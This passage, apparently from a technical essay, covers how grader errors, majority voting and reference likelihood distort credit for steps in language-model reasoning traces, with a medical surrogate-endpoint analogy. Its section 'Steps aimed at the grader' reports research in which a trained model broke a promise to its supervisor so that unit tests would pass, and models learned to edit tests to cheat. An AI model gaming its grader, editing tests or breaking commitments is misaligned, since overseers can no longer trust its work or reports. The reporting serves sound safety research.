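Shrinkage also changes how many steps look important. Under this grader, a step needs a true effect of about 0.146 to reach the 0.1 that Du and colleagues require of a consequential step, so steps with true effects between 0.1 and 0.146 are missed. Someone comparing mathematics, graded by a checker, with advice, graded by a lenient judge, could easily conclude that advice contains fewer consequential steps, when the only difference was in the grading. Dividing by t − f corrects the size of the effects, as Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* for the closely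 related problem of comparing two versions of a product. But it doesn't remove the noise, and it requires knowing t and f, which means having some answers with trusted labels.

The same factor matters in training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether a noisy grader only slows learning or changes its final outcome. They used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python while deliberately corrupting the pass/fail verdicts. Accuracy rose when t − f was above zero and fell steadily when it was below zero. Around zero, the model had nothing to learn from. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't undo the shrinkage. When half the answers are good, the average advantages of good and bad answers differ by 2.0 under a perfect grader and by about 1.4 under the lenient grader above.

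In their mathematical model, training with any positive t − f eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader, but the type of grading mistake affects how fast errors disappear late in training. If the grader never fails a good answer, the share of bad answers shrinks in proportion to 1/time², even if the grader passes some bad ones. Failing some good answers slows this to 1/time.

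These results are reassuring, but they depend on the grading errors being unrelated to what the answer looks like. In these experiments, every bad program was equally likely to get a false pass. A human or a language model reading career advice is unlikely to be fooled equally by all bad answers.

### When the step changes the error rate

In the example of the user with six weeks of savings, the fourth step of the trace is the reassuring summary. This step could slightly lower the chance that the final advice is sound, because it plays down the money problem. It could also make unsound advice seem more considered, so that the grader passes more of it.

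| | Before the summary | After the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are truly good | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Good answers that pass (t) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bad answers that pass (f) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pass rate | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The true advantage of the summary is −0.02 and its proxy advantage is +0.09. A step that did harm looks like one of the more helpful steps in the trace. Writing f₁ and f₂ for the two rates of false passes, the proxy advantage splits into two parts:

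(t − f₁)(p₂ − p₁) + (f₂ − f₁)(1 − p₂) = −0.014 + 0.104 = 0.09

The first part is the true effect after shrinkage, and the second is what the step gains by getting more bad answers through.

These numbers are invented, and the reversal doesn't require the rate of false passes to double. The second part outweighs the first once f rises from 0.20 to about 0.227, so an increase of less than three percentage points is enough to hide the harm. The second part also grows with the share of bad answers, so it is larger on questions the model usually gets wrong, where a persuasive step can make more bad answers pass.

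A change in t can also make a step look worse than it is. An honest admission of doubt, for instance, might lead a grader to fail some good answers that it would otherwise have passed. Schultzberg gives an example, again using two versions of a product instead of two points in a trace. The judge passes 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones from the old version, but only 87% of good outputs from the new version. A real improvement of 2.0 points then appears as a decline of 0.25 points.

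More reruns don't help, because they narrow the margin of error around +0.09 and make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Hiding the trace from the grader helps somewhat, because a soothing sentence in the trace can no longer influence the grader directly. But that sentence can still lead the model to write a more soothing answer, which the grader has to read.

Most steps in a trace have small true effects, and grader error distorts the apparent importance of these steps the most. If a typical step changes the real chance of success by a percentage point or two and the grader's error by about as much, a ranking of steps by proxy advantage will largely reflect their effect on that error.

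### The heart drugs that worked on the wrong thing

Medicine has long relied on imperfect outcome measures, sometimes with bad results. It can take years to find out whether a treatment keeps people alive, so trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, which is quicker to observe and should predict the real outcome.

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack have a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to hope the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on 1,498 patients. It admitted only people whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so by this surrogate measure the treatment had succeeded before the trial began. The investigators stopped the trial early. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients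 on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate goes with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. The reassuring summary fits this definition because it raises the pass rate while lowering quality, even though answers that pass are much more likely to be good than answers that fail, both before the summary and after it. Someone who checked the grader's verdicts against an expert's would find 85% agreement on answers generated from before the summary and 74% on answers generated from after it. Neither figure looks alarming or would show that the grader has the direction of the summary's effect wrong.

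The paradox can arise when a treatment affects the true outcome through a path that bypasses the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a treatment that improves the surrogate but also carries a risk of lethal toxicity. If the toxicity grows along with the benefit, better surrogate readings may bring no gain in survival. In a reasoning trace, a step may instead bypass quality and raise the score directly.

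The statistician Ross Prentice made the best-known attempt to define when a surrogate is safe, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). He proposed that a test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, this requires the surrogate to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. Once we know a patient's surrogate reading, also knowing which treatment they had should not help us predict their outcome. This is hard to satisfy even in medicine, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

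Prentice's criterion is the wrong test for steps in a trace because it rejects the lenient grader with steady error rates, which gets the sign of every step's effect right and keeps the steps in order. Suppose a step raises the share of good answers from 50% to 60%. Among the answers this grader passes, the share that are good rises from 76% to 83%. Knowing both the verdict and whether the step was there therefore tells us more about quality than knowing the verdict alone, which violates the criterion.

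The reason is that the two kinds of surrogate play different causal roles. Doctors thought drugs affected the risk of death through extra heartbeats, whereas a grader's verdict comes after the answer and doesn't affect its quality. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) likewise treats a judge's score as a measurement of the answer, not a cause of the outcome. For a measurement, the useful condition is the reverse: given the answer's true quality, the score should not depend on whether the step was there. For a pass/fail grader, this means that t and f should be the same with or without the step.

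Another idea from medicine carries over better. Researchers can compare many trials to see whether the treatments that improved a surrogate more also improved survival more. This is a different property from predicting survival from patient to patient, and Schultzberg, applying the idea to software changes, proves that neither property guarantees the other. The equivalent for reasoning would be to take many steps with known true advantages and test whether their proxy advantages predict them. Each kind of step would need to be tested separately, because pooling can create a misleading correlation. Schultzberg constructs two classes of changes in which the proxy effect is unrelated to the true effect within each class. When he pools them, the squared correlation is 0.81, because one class has higher averages on both measures. Pooling calculations with pleasantries could easily produce the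 same illusion.

Researchers studying traces can rerun a model many times from the same starting point, with and without a given step. This gives them a large advantage over doctors, who can't repeatedly test a drug and a placebo on the same patient from the same starting point. But doctors could eventually check an imperfect measure by counting deaths. The career advice has no comparable outcome to count, so the "true" labels in any check will be someone's judgment.

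Landesberg and Narayan propose a routine check of this sort. They use a small set of trusted labels to convert a judge's scores into estimates of quality. For each new system, they label some of its answers and test whether the estimates are still right on average. On 4,961 prompts, the conversion held for three other systems but overstated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. Their trusted labels came from another language model, GPT-5, so the result shows that the test can detect a change in how two graders' scores relate, but not that either grader was right.

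The same test could compare answers generated from before and after a step. We would need only about 80 bad answers on each side of the step for an 80% chance of detecting a large bias, such as a rise in f from 0.2 to 0.4. To detect the rise to 0.227 that was enough to hide the harm, we would need about 3,600 bad answers on each side, which means labelling about 7,200 answers per side if half are bad. With about 9,800 labelled answers on each side, we could measure the true drop from 0.50 to 0.48 directly, without the grader.

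*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's findings to heart conditions that the trial never studied. Findings about a grader can be overextended in the same way. A grader that scores career advice too highly when it is reassuring may still judge travel plans well, and one that passes an audit on travel plans may still overrate reassuring answers on other topics.

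### Ceilings and blind spots

So far the distortions have come from answers getting the wrong score. A grader can also hide a step's importance by giving different answers the same score.

This happens when scores reach a ceiling. If a grader gives nine or ten out of ten to any polite, well-organised advice, a step that turns decent advice into excellent advice can hardly raise the score. In terms of the decomposition, the step improves q but lowers e by the same amount. Gandhi and colleagues saw their agents' pass rate against a fixed list of criteria reach the mid-90s within about 25 of 100 training steps and stay there, so for most of the run the score barely distinguished better attempts from worse ones.

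A flat line on a chart of step values may mean that the model would have given equally good advice whatever steps it wrote, as when an expert's opinion in the prompt had already settled the verdict. It may also mean that the advice improved a great deal but the grader's scores could not reflect it. Regrading the same reruns to a stricter standard would help tell these cases apart.

Measuring pass rates in log-odds, the logarithm of passes divided by failures, can help a little. A rise from 95% to 98% is only three points, but it cuts failures by more than half. In log-odds it is a change of 0.95, compared with 0.12 for a rise from 50% to 53%. This makes effects near the ceiling comparable with effects in the middle, but estimating such low failure rates accurately takes many reruns, and no change of scale can recover a difference between two answers that both get full marks.

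A blind spot in the grader has much the same effect. Suppose good advice about the start-up depends on both the money and the friendship, but the grader scores only how well the answer deals with the money. The step on how working together could affect the friendship may be the most valuable one in the trace, but its proxy advantage will be about zero. If answers have a length limit, the proxy advantage could even be negative, because a paragraph on the friendship leaves less space to discuss the savings.

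Precise measurements don't prevent this. Schultzberg analysed 183 headline changes from an archive of randomised tests by the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the archive recorded how often readers clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but after a correction for noise, changes in clarity accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the changes in clicks. The weak result is no surprise, because Schultzberg chose a judge of clarity knowing that it might not predict clicks. But the ratings alone would not have revealed the problem, and for the friendship there is no outcome record like the clicks to compare them with.

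### Steps aimed at the grader

So far the model has stayed the same and only the grading has varied. Training also changes the model, according to the proxy advantage. If two steps are equally common and each has a proxy advantage of 0.05, training reinforces them equally, even if one improves the advice and the other only makes the grader more likely to approve it. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Training may well favor steps aimed at the grader, because a better analysis of someone's finances takes ability that the model may lack, while a warm closing line is easy to write and suits almost any question.

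Such steps are also hard to find after training. The previous section's factor of 1 − π, where π is the probability that the model writes the step, applies to proxy advantages too. Suppose a reassuring line raises the pass rate by 0.2 compared with leaving it out. When the model writes the line 10% of the time, its proxy advantage is 0.18. Once training has raised that frequency to 95%, the proxy advantage is only 0.01, and the line looks like harmless filler. Researchers who measured step importance only in the finished model would therefore miss the steps that the grader's errors had made common.

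There is some evidence that training pushes models towards following their grader. It comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader and the developers agree, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

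Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one way of writing a list in Python and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. The more their code followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the researchers judged the original model to be. The documents described what the grader and users preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

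The researchers found that they needed to set two parties against each other. In an earlier version with only one party, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised that as a test.

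The main results come from four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader as training went on, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. This rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When neither party was the grader, the balance between them changed comparatively little.

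A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents instead had the grader rewarding honesty and leadership wanting the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so most of the gap between its two rates came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

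In one trace from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then asked itself "Would grader mark that as a pass?", reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word, and decided to break the promise. That question probably has a large positive advantage if the score counts only passing tests, and a large negative one if it counts honesty.

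However, the study measured the models' behaviour, not how many of their steps were about the grader. It cites earlier research by two of its co-authors in which reasoning about graders became more common over the same o3 run. In its own tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. The evidence that training increases the number of these written steps is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changes behaviour.

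The o3 run also can't show how much an imperfect grader contributed, because there was no parallel run with a better one. A comparison using models from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, comes closer. Redwood had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both had learned to do so. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15. None of the invented documents mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have become more sensitive to graders in general, as well as learning that specific trick.

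Højmark and colleagues caution that their evidence on the course of training comes from a single run, and that most of their tests were short programming tasks. It is not known whether a model trained on a judge's opinion of its career advice would change in the same way. If it did, the change could be easier to miss, because the model may reason about the grader without writing that reasoning in its trace. The study cites an Anthropic finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

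## Agreement among the model's own answers

If even a lenient judge can't grade the career advice, we can still score it using the model's own answers. We run the model many times on the same question and treat the most common answer as right. This vote can replace an unlucky first answer, whereas self-advantage uses the model's original answer as its target.

### Counting votes and grouping meanings

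Measuring agreement among short answers only requires counting. Given N answers y₁ to y_N, the label is the most common answer, a, and each answer scores 1 if it equals the label and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this majority voting, or self-consistency, but as Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the usual rule is a plurality, so an answer can win with well under half the votes.

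Free text is harder, because "keep your job" and "don't resign yet" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the usual solution, which Farquhar and colleagues developed. Researchers sample several answers, group them by meaning, and measure how widely they spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

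H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it reaches log₂ K bits when they spread evenly over K groups.

Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "Stay until the company can pay you, then go" entails "Stay for now", but "Stay for now" doesn't entail going later, so they belong in different groups. Long answers are hard to group this way because one extra detail, such as "and ask for a written contract", separates answers that otherwise agree. If 100 long answers all end up in separate groups before and after every step, the entropy stays at 6.6 bits and no step gets credit. It is better to extract each answer's recommendation first and group only the recommendations.

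The grouping procedure can also affect the result. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to compare answers in pairs and groups all answers linked by a chain of matches, so a group can contain two answers that don't match each other. The same paper samples its completions from a shared prefix, as step credit requires.

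### What a step earns by settling the model

Under this measure, a step's credit can be the rise in the largest group's share or the fall in entropy when the step is added. The invented shares below illustrate both for the user with six weeks of savings.

| Point in the trace | Stay | Go | Wait until the company can pay | Largest share | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the savings sentence | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.56 |
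| After the savings sentence | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| After the friendship step | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.37 |
| After the reassuring summary | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| After the recommendation to stay | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The savings sentence gets a credit of 0.20 under the first definition and 0.26 bits under the second. This seems reasonable, since the sentence rules out a risky option.

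Now suppose that waiting is the best advice for this user. The friendship step, that a flat refusal could hurt the friend, raises the share of "wait" from 0.30 to 0.45. A checker would give it an advantage of +0.15. Agreement gives it −0.15, or −0.07 bits, because it lowered the leading answer's share and left the model's answers more divided. This time the reassuring summary is that there is nothing wrong with a steady job. It adds no new consideration and moves the model away from the best answer. A checker would give it −0.25, but agreement gives it +0.30, or 0.38 bits, more than the savings sentence received.

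Under both definitions, credit also doesn't depend on which answer is most common. If a step only rearranged the same percentages among the answers, so that 60% favored going instead of staying, it would get no credit, even though it reversed the advice.

Another limitation is that agreement can divide credit within a trace, but it gives good and bad traces from the same starting point the same total credit. Every finished trace makes one recommendation, so the entropy at the end is always zero, and the falls in entropy always sum to the entropy at the start. For this question, the total from the savings sentence onward is 1.56 bits whether the model finally recommends staying, going or waiting. With a checker, a trace that ends in a wrong answer has a negative total.

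If we fix the label at the start instead, we can assess voting with the previous section's error rates, where t is the share of good answers that a grader passes and f is the share of bad answers it passes. On a question with one right answer, a vote that picks it gives t = 1 and f = 0, which makes it a perfect checker. A vote that picks a wrong answer gives t = 0 and an f above zero, so t − f is negative. Voting is therefore a perfect checker on some questions and favors bad answers on others, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

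### Why the vote is often right

The defence of voting is a classic result about juries, known as Condorcet's jury theorem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states it for language models. If each of N answers is independently right with probability p, and p is above one half, then the probability that most of them are right is

P = Σₖ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2

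If N answers are independent and each is right with probability p above 0.5, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as N grows. With p = 0.6, a vote of 11 answers is right about 75% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. With p = 0.4, a vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Separate reruns of a model make their random choices independently, but they share the same training, and so the same misconceptions. Suppose that each answer is right with probability 0.8 on 70% of questions and with probability 0.2 on the rest. A single answer is then right 62% of the time. Majority voting can never raise accuracy above 70%, because on the other 30% of questions more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If each answer instead had an independent 62% chance of being right on every question, enough votes would bring accuracy close to 100%.

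*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a vote in the same way. One part is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of answers grows. The other is the bias the majority would still have with unlimited answers, which in general nobody can identify without outside supervision.

The number of possible wrong answers also matters. When a question has thousands of possible answers, the right one can win with 20% of the vote if the mistakes scatter. Arithmetic slips tend to scatter, since there is no reason for two of them to produce the same wrong number. If a question about a job has only three possible recommendations, the answers can't scatter much, and a general leaning towards caution would push every rerun the same way. Agreement therefore tracks correctness best when a question has one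 right answer and many possible wrong ones, and the model has no systematic misconception, conditions that are common in mathematics but rare in advice.

Some questions have several good answers, like the theorem with 200 proofs for which models gave only Euclid's. On such questions, a vote counts all but one of the good answers as mistakes. *MS-TTRL* (2026), which studies training on questions with multiple solutions, notes that most existing methods depend on how often an answer appears.

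### Training on agreement and confidence

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the vote as a training signal. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions without the correct answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, the most common answer becomes the label, and GRPO trains on 32 of the answers, rewarding those that match the label. The accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Across six models, the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 7 to 40 points. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where wrong answers are spread over only a few options, the changes ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points.

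On the AIME questions, the vote initially picked the right label only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This is possible because of what Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer that differs from the wrong label still correctly gets a zero. The two percentages imply that about 87% of rewards were correct even on the questions with wrong labels. But on those questions, every right answer got a zero and only wrong answers got a 1.

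Confidence is a related signal that needs no vote. Zhao and colleagues trained models to maximise self-certainty, which compares the model's prediction for each next token with a uniform distribution U over its vocabulary:

self-certainty = average over tokens i of KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

Self-certainty is high when the model strongly favours a few tokens. Intuitor, which trains a model on its own self-certainty, raised a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training on true answers and training on a plurality vote both reached 63.6%. On a programming test that the training had not covered, Intuitor scored 15.3%, compared with about 8.5% for the other two methods. Self-certainty is appealing for crediting steps because it scores every token without any reruns. But it measures how sure the model is of its wording, and a stock phrase can be very predictable without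 affecting the recommendation.

These early gains didn't always last. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on votes over about 17,000 problems. Its performance at first improved as fast as with true labels, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed while its reward shot up. By the end, it was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. That strategy is optimal under this reward because always giving the same answer makes the vote unanimous. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after another collapse under majority voting, the reasoning traces remained largely orderly, but the model put a wrong but consistent answer in the box at the end. A reader who judged the steps by their appearance could miss the problem.

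In 2026, He, Zuo and colleagues, in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explained why collapse is so common. If p is the current share of the leading answer and the model trains fully on one round of votes, its new share is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by a constant. If that constant were 2, "stay" would go from 40% to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% in four rounds. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but He and colleagues prove that the share still converges to 1 as long as the same answer keeps the lead and its share keeps growing. In the limit, traces that reach the leading answer keep their original proportions to one another. The reward therefore never distinguishes a careful argument for staying from a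 careless one.

The experiments largely fit the theory. Using a confidence reward, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time. For 22 of them, training only made the model surer of the answer it already favoured, right or wrong. In larger runs, training with majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, even with the most stable settings. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided this, apparently because it changed the model much less.

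Average accuracy can rise even as a model gets worse on many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem across three models. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while the models got worse on 21.6%. The weakest model, a three-billion-parameter Llama from Meta, got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, although its overall score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Early in training, while the votes were still changing, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of its samples. Once the votes had settled, it appeared in 3.3%. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, largely avoided this because it already solved most of the problems. As with the friendship step, but on a larger scale, training suppresses a correct minority answer along with the steps that lead to it.

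Starting from a better model helps to a limited extent. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority voting improved only models specialised in mathematics, and that training on self-certainty eventually collapsed in every setting they tried. The collapse seems to conflict with the results for Intuitor, but Rahman and colleagues trained long past the point where early gains appear. They did get majority voting to work on a Llama model by first training it on worked reasoning traces. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help.

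Another remedy is to reward variety, so that the minority answer survives. In November 2026, Hwang and Hwang, in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how much variety is needed. In one of their models, the reward for an answer is its current share, and a second force of strength c pulls the shares towards equality. With n possible answers, the model almost always commits to the answer that starts with the largest share if c is below 1/n, and ends up evenly divided if c is above n/(4(n − 1)). For the three job recommendations, the model settles on staying if c is below 0.333 and recommends each option a third of the time if c is above 0.375. Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on the starting shares. No value of c makes "wait" the winner, because a force that treats all answers alike never changes their order. In an experiment on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers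 kept more correct answers among the samples but lowered the accuracy of a single attempt.

### Gains from random rewards

Many of these studies measure success by how much accuracy improves, but one experiment suggests that a reward can improve accuracy without crediting useful steps. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with five different rewards, including one that randomly gave each answer a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 points with true labels, 27.1 with majority votes, 24.1 with a reward only for answers that matched a wrong label, and 21.4 with the random reward.

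A random reward doesn't depend on the text, so every step has a true advantage of zero under it. The 21.4-point gain must have come from something other than credit for good steps. Shao and colleagues noticed that this model often writes Python code in its reasoning, though it can't run it, and that its answers are right 60.9% of the time when it writes code and 28.0% when it doesn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards. They attribute this increase to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In their analysis, clipping tends to amplify whatever the model already does often.

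Others dispute this explanation, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two alternatives. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The other is that stronger models benefit more generally, since the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and gains also appear in models outside the Qwen family. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that the starting scores in such studies are often too low, so training gets credit for gains that a better prompt would have achieved. These explanations could all be partly right, but under any of them, the gain is not evidence that the reward identified good steps.

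Majority voting beat the random reward by only 5.7 points on this model. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's training data ended, true labels clearly did best, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues found that TTRL often produced no gain on other model families, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains on Llama and Mistral models. A convincing test of a new reward should therefore include a random reward for comparison, a model from another family, and questions written after the model's training data ended.

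A result from He and colleagues supports the same caution. They trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer was usually wrong, so nearly every reward reinforced a mistake. The model's scores on two other math tests still rose.

### Changing the question instead of rerunning it

For value-laden questions, we learn more by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the recommendation changes than by asking the same question repeatedly. We might reword the request, list the options in another order, or reverse the roles so that the friend is the one asking.

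Suppose there are only two options, and the model recommends staying 90% of the time when that option comes first and 30% when it comes last. Pooling the two versions gives 60% for staying. A second model recommends staying 60% of the time in either order, so the pooled result is the same. The entropy of pooled answers splits into two parts:

pooled entropy = average entropy within a version + divergence between versions

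The second term, the entropy between versions, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both models have a pooled entropy of 0.97 bits. In the first model, 0.67 bits lie within versions of the question and 0.30 between them, while in the second all 0.97 bits lie within versions. The first model scores higher on ordinary agreement because its answers vary less within each version, even though its advice depends on the order of a list.

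The divergence gives us another way to credit steps. We can measure it before and after a step in every version, and credit the step if the versions move closer together. The friendship step would not lose credit for favouring a minority view if it moved every version equally. This matters for questions on which people disagree, since a model may have good reason to be divided. In practice, the step often needs rewording to fit another version of the question, and sentences inserted into a trace can have weaker effects than those the model wrote itself.

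Inconsistency proves a fault when two versions of a question differ only in ways that could not matter under anyone's values. The clearest example is the order of the options. If a model's recommendation systematically depends on that order, something other than its stated reasons is influencing it, even if both options are acceptable. A single reversal is not enough evidence, because a model that picks one option 60% of the time and the other 40% will often give different answers by chance. Reversing roles can also show that an answer is wrong, even if we don't know which one, as when two friends each describe the same quarrel and the model tells each that the other is entirely to blame.

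Other changes seem irrelevant but can affect what the right answer is. "Should I quit?" and "should I take a chance on this?" describe the same decision, but the second reveals something about what the user wants, and good advice might reflect that. Reversing the roles in the start-up case may not be a fair test if the friend has two years of savings and the user has six weeks. Someone has to judge that a change was irrelevant before counting a difference in the answers as a fault, and people can disagree about that judgment on moral questions.

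Consistency doesn't prove that advice is sound, because a bad principle can be applied as consistently as a good one. A model that tells everyone to keep their present job, whatever their savings, would pass all three tests. Training a model to be consistent has the same weakness. *Co-rewarding* rewards agreement across rephrased versions of a question, which makes it harder for a model to exploit quirks of one wording, but a model that gives the same answer to every question would still receive the full reward.

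## How likely the reasoning makes a reference answer

We need something from outside the model to tell good advice from merely consistent advice. Sometimes an expert has written a good answer, but no program can check whether a different answer is equally good. We can still use the expert's answer as a reference. We give the model the question and its own reasoning trace, followed by the reference answer, and measure the probability that the model assigns to each word of that answer. The trace scores higher the more probable it makes the reference answer.

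Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. Let x be the prompt, z the trace, y the model's answer and y* the reference. If only one exact string counts as correct, then

E[1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = π(y* | x, z)

The left side is a checker's average verdict over many sampled answers, and the right side is a probability the model can calculate in one pass. The two are equal, but calculating the probability avoids the noise from sampling answers.

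The equality fails when a checker would also accept other strings, such as 1.6 for a reference of 8/5. Zhou and colleagues used only references of fewer than seven tokens, where this matters less. Their method raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Training with a second model as the checker reached 65.9%. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses reference likelihood to supplement a checker, because a pass/fail verdict is the same for two traces that both end in wrong answers.

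### From a trace to its steps

To credit single steps, we calculate the probability of the reference after each one. If the trace has steps s₁ to sₙ, then

Lⱼ = log π(y* | x, s₁, …, sⱼ)

gain of step j = Lⱼ − Lⱼ₋₁

As with advantages, the gains add up to the total change between the start of the trace and its end.

Unlike agreement, this measure depends on which answer the model is moving towards. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives an example with two possible answers, each starting at 50%. The model's next step is equally likely to raise the right answer's probability to 90% or lower it to 10%. Entropy falls by the same amount either way, but the right answer's log-probability rises by 0.59 in the first case and falls by 1.61 in the second.

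Those two gains average −0.51, even though the average chance of the right answer is still 50%. True advantages average zero over the steps a model might take. The logarithm therefore penalises steps that could go either way, and training on it discourages a model from taking them.

The reference answer also comes directly after step j, before the model has finished reasoning. This is the same forced-answer shortcut that missed the key step in the binary-digits problem. A plan such as "let me work out when the savings run out" may get no credit, while the calculation that follows gets all of it.

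*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to creative writing. It counts a step as a productive reflection if the step contains a phrase such as "wait", "but" or "let me think" and raises the log-probability of the reference. A trace with k such steps gets a reward of tanh(k/2), which is 0.46 for one step, 0.76 for two and 0.91 for three. A fourth adds only 0.06, so the model gains little from adding many more.

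The count ignores the size of each gain so that random swings don't dominate. It also ignores losses, so a model could earn credit for correcting a mistake it had just made, such as suggesting quitting tomorrow and then writing "but wait, the savings cover six weeks". A second reward partly guards against this by ranking each complete response against others to the same prompt by how likely it makes the reference answer. Training combines the two rewards into one score for the whole response, so the step gains affect how much credit a response gets but not which of its steps receive it.

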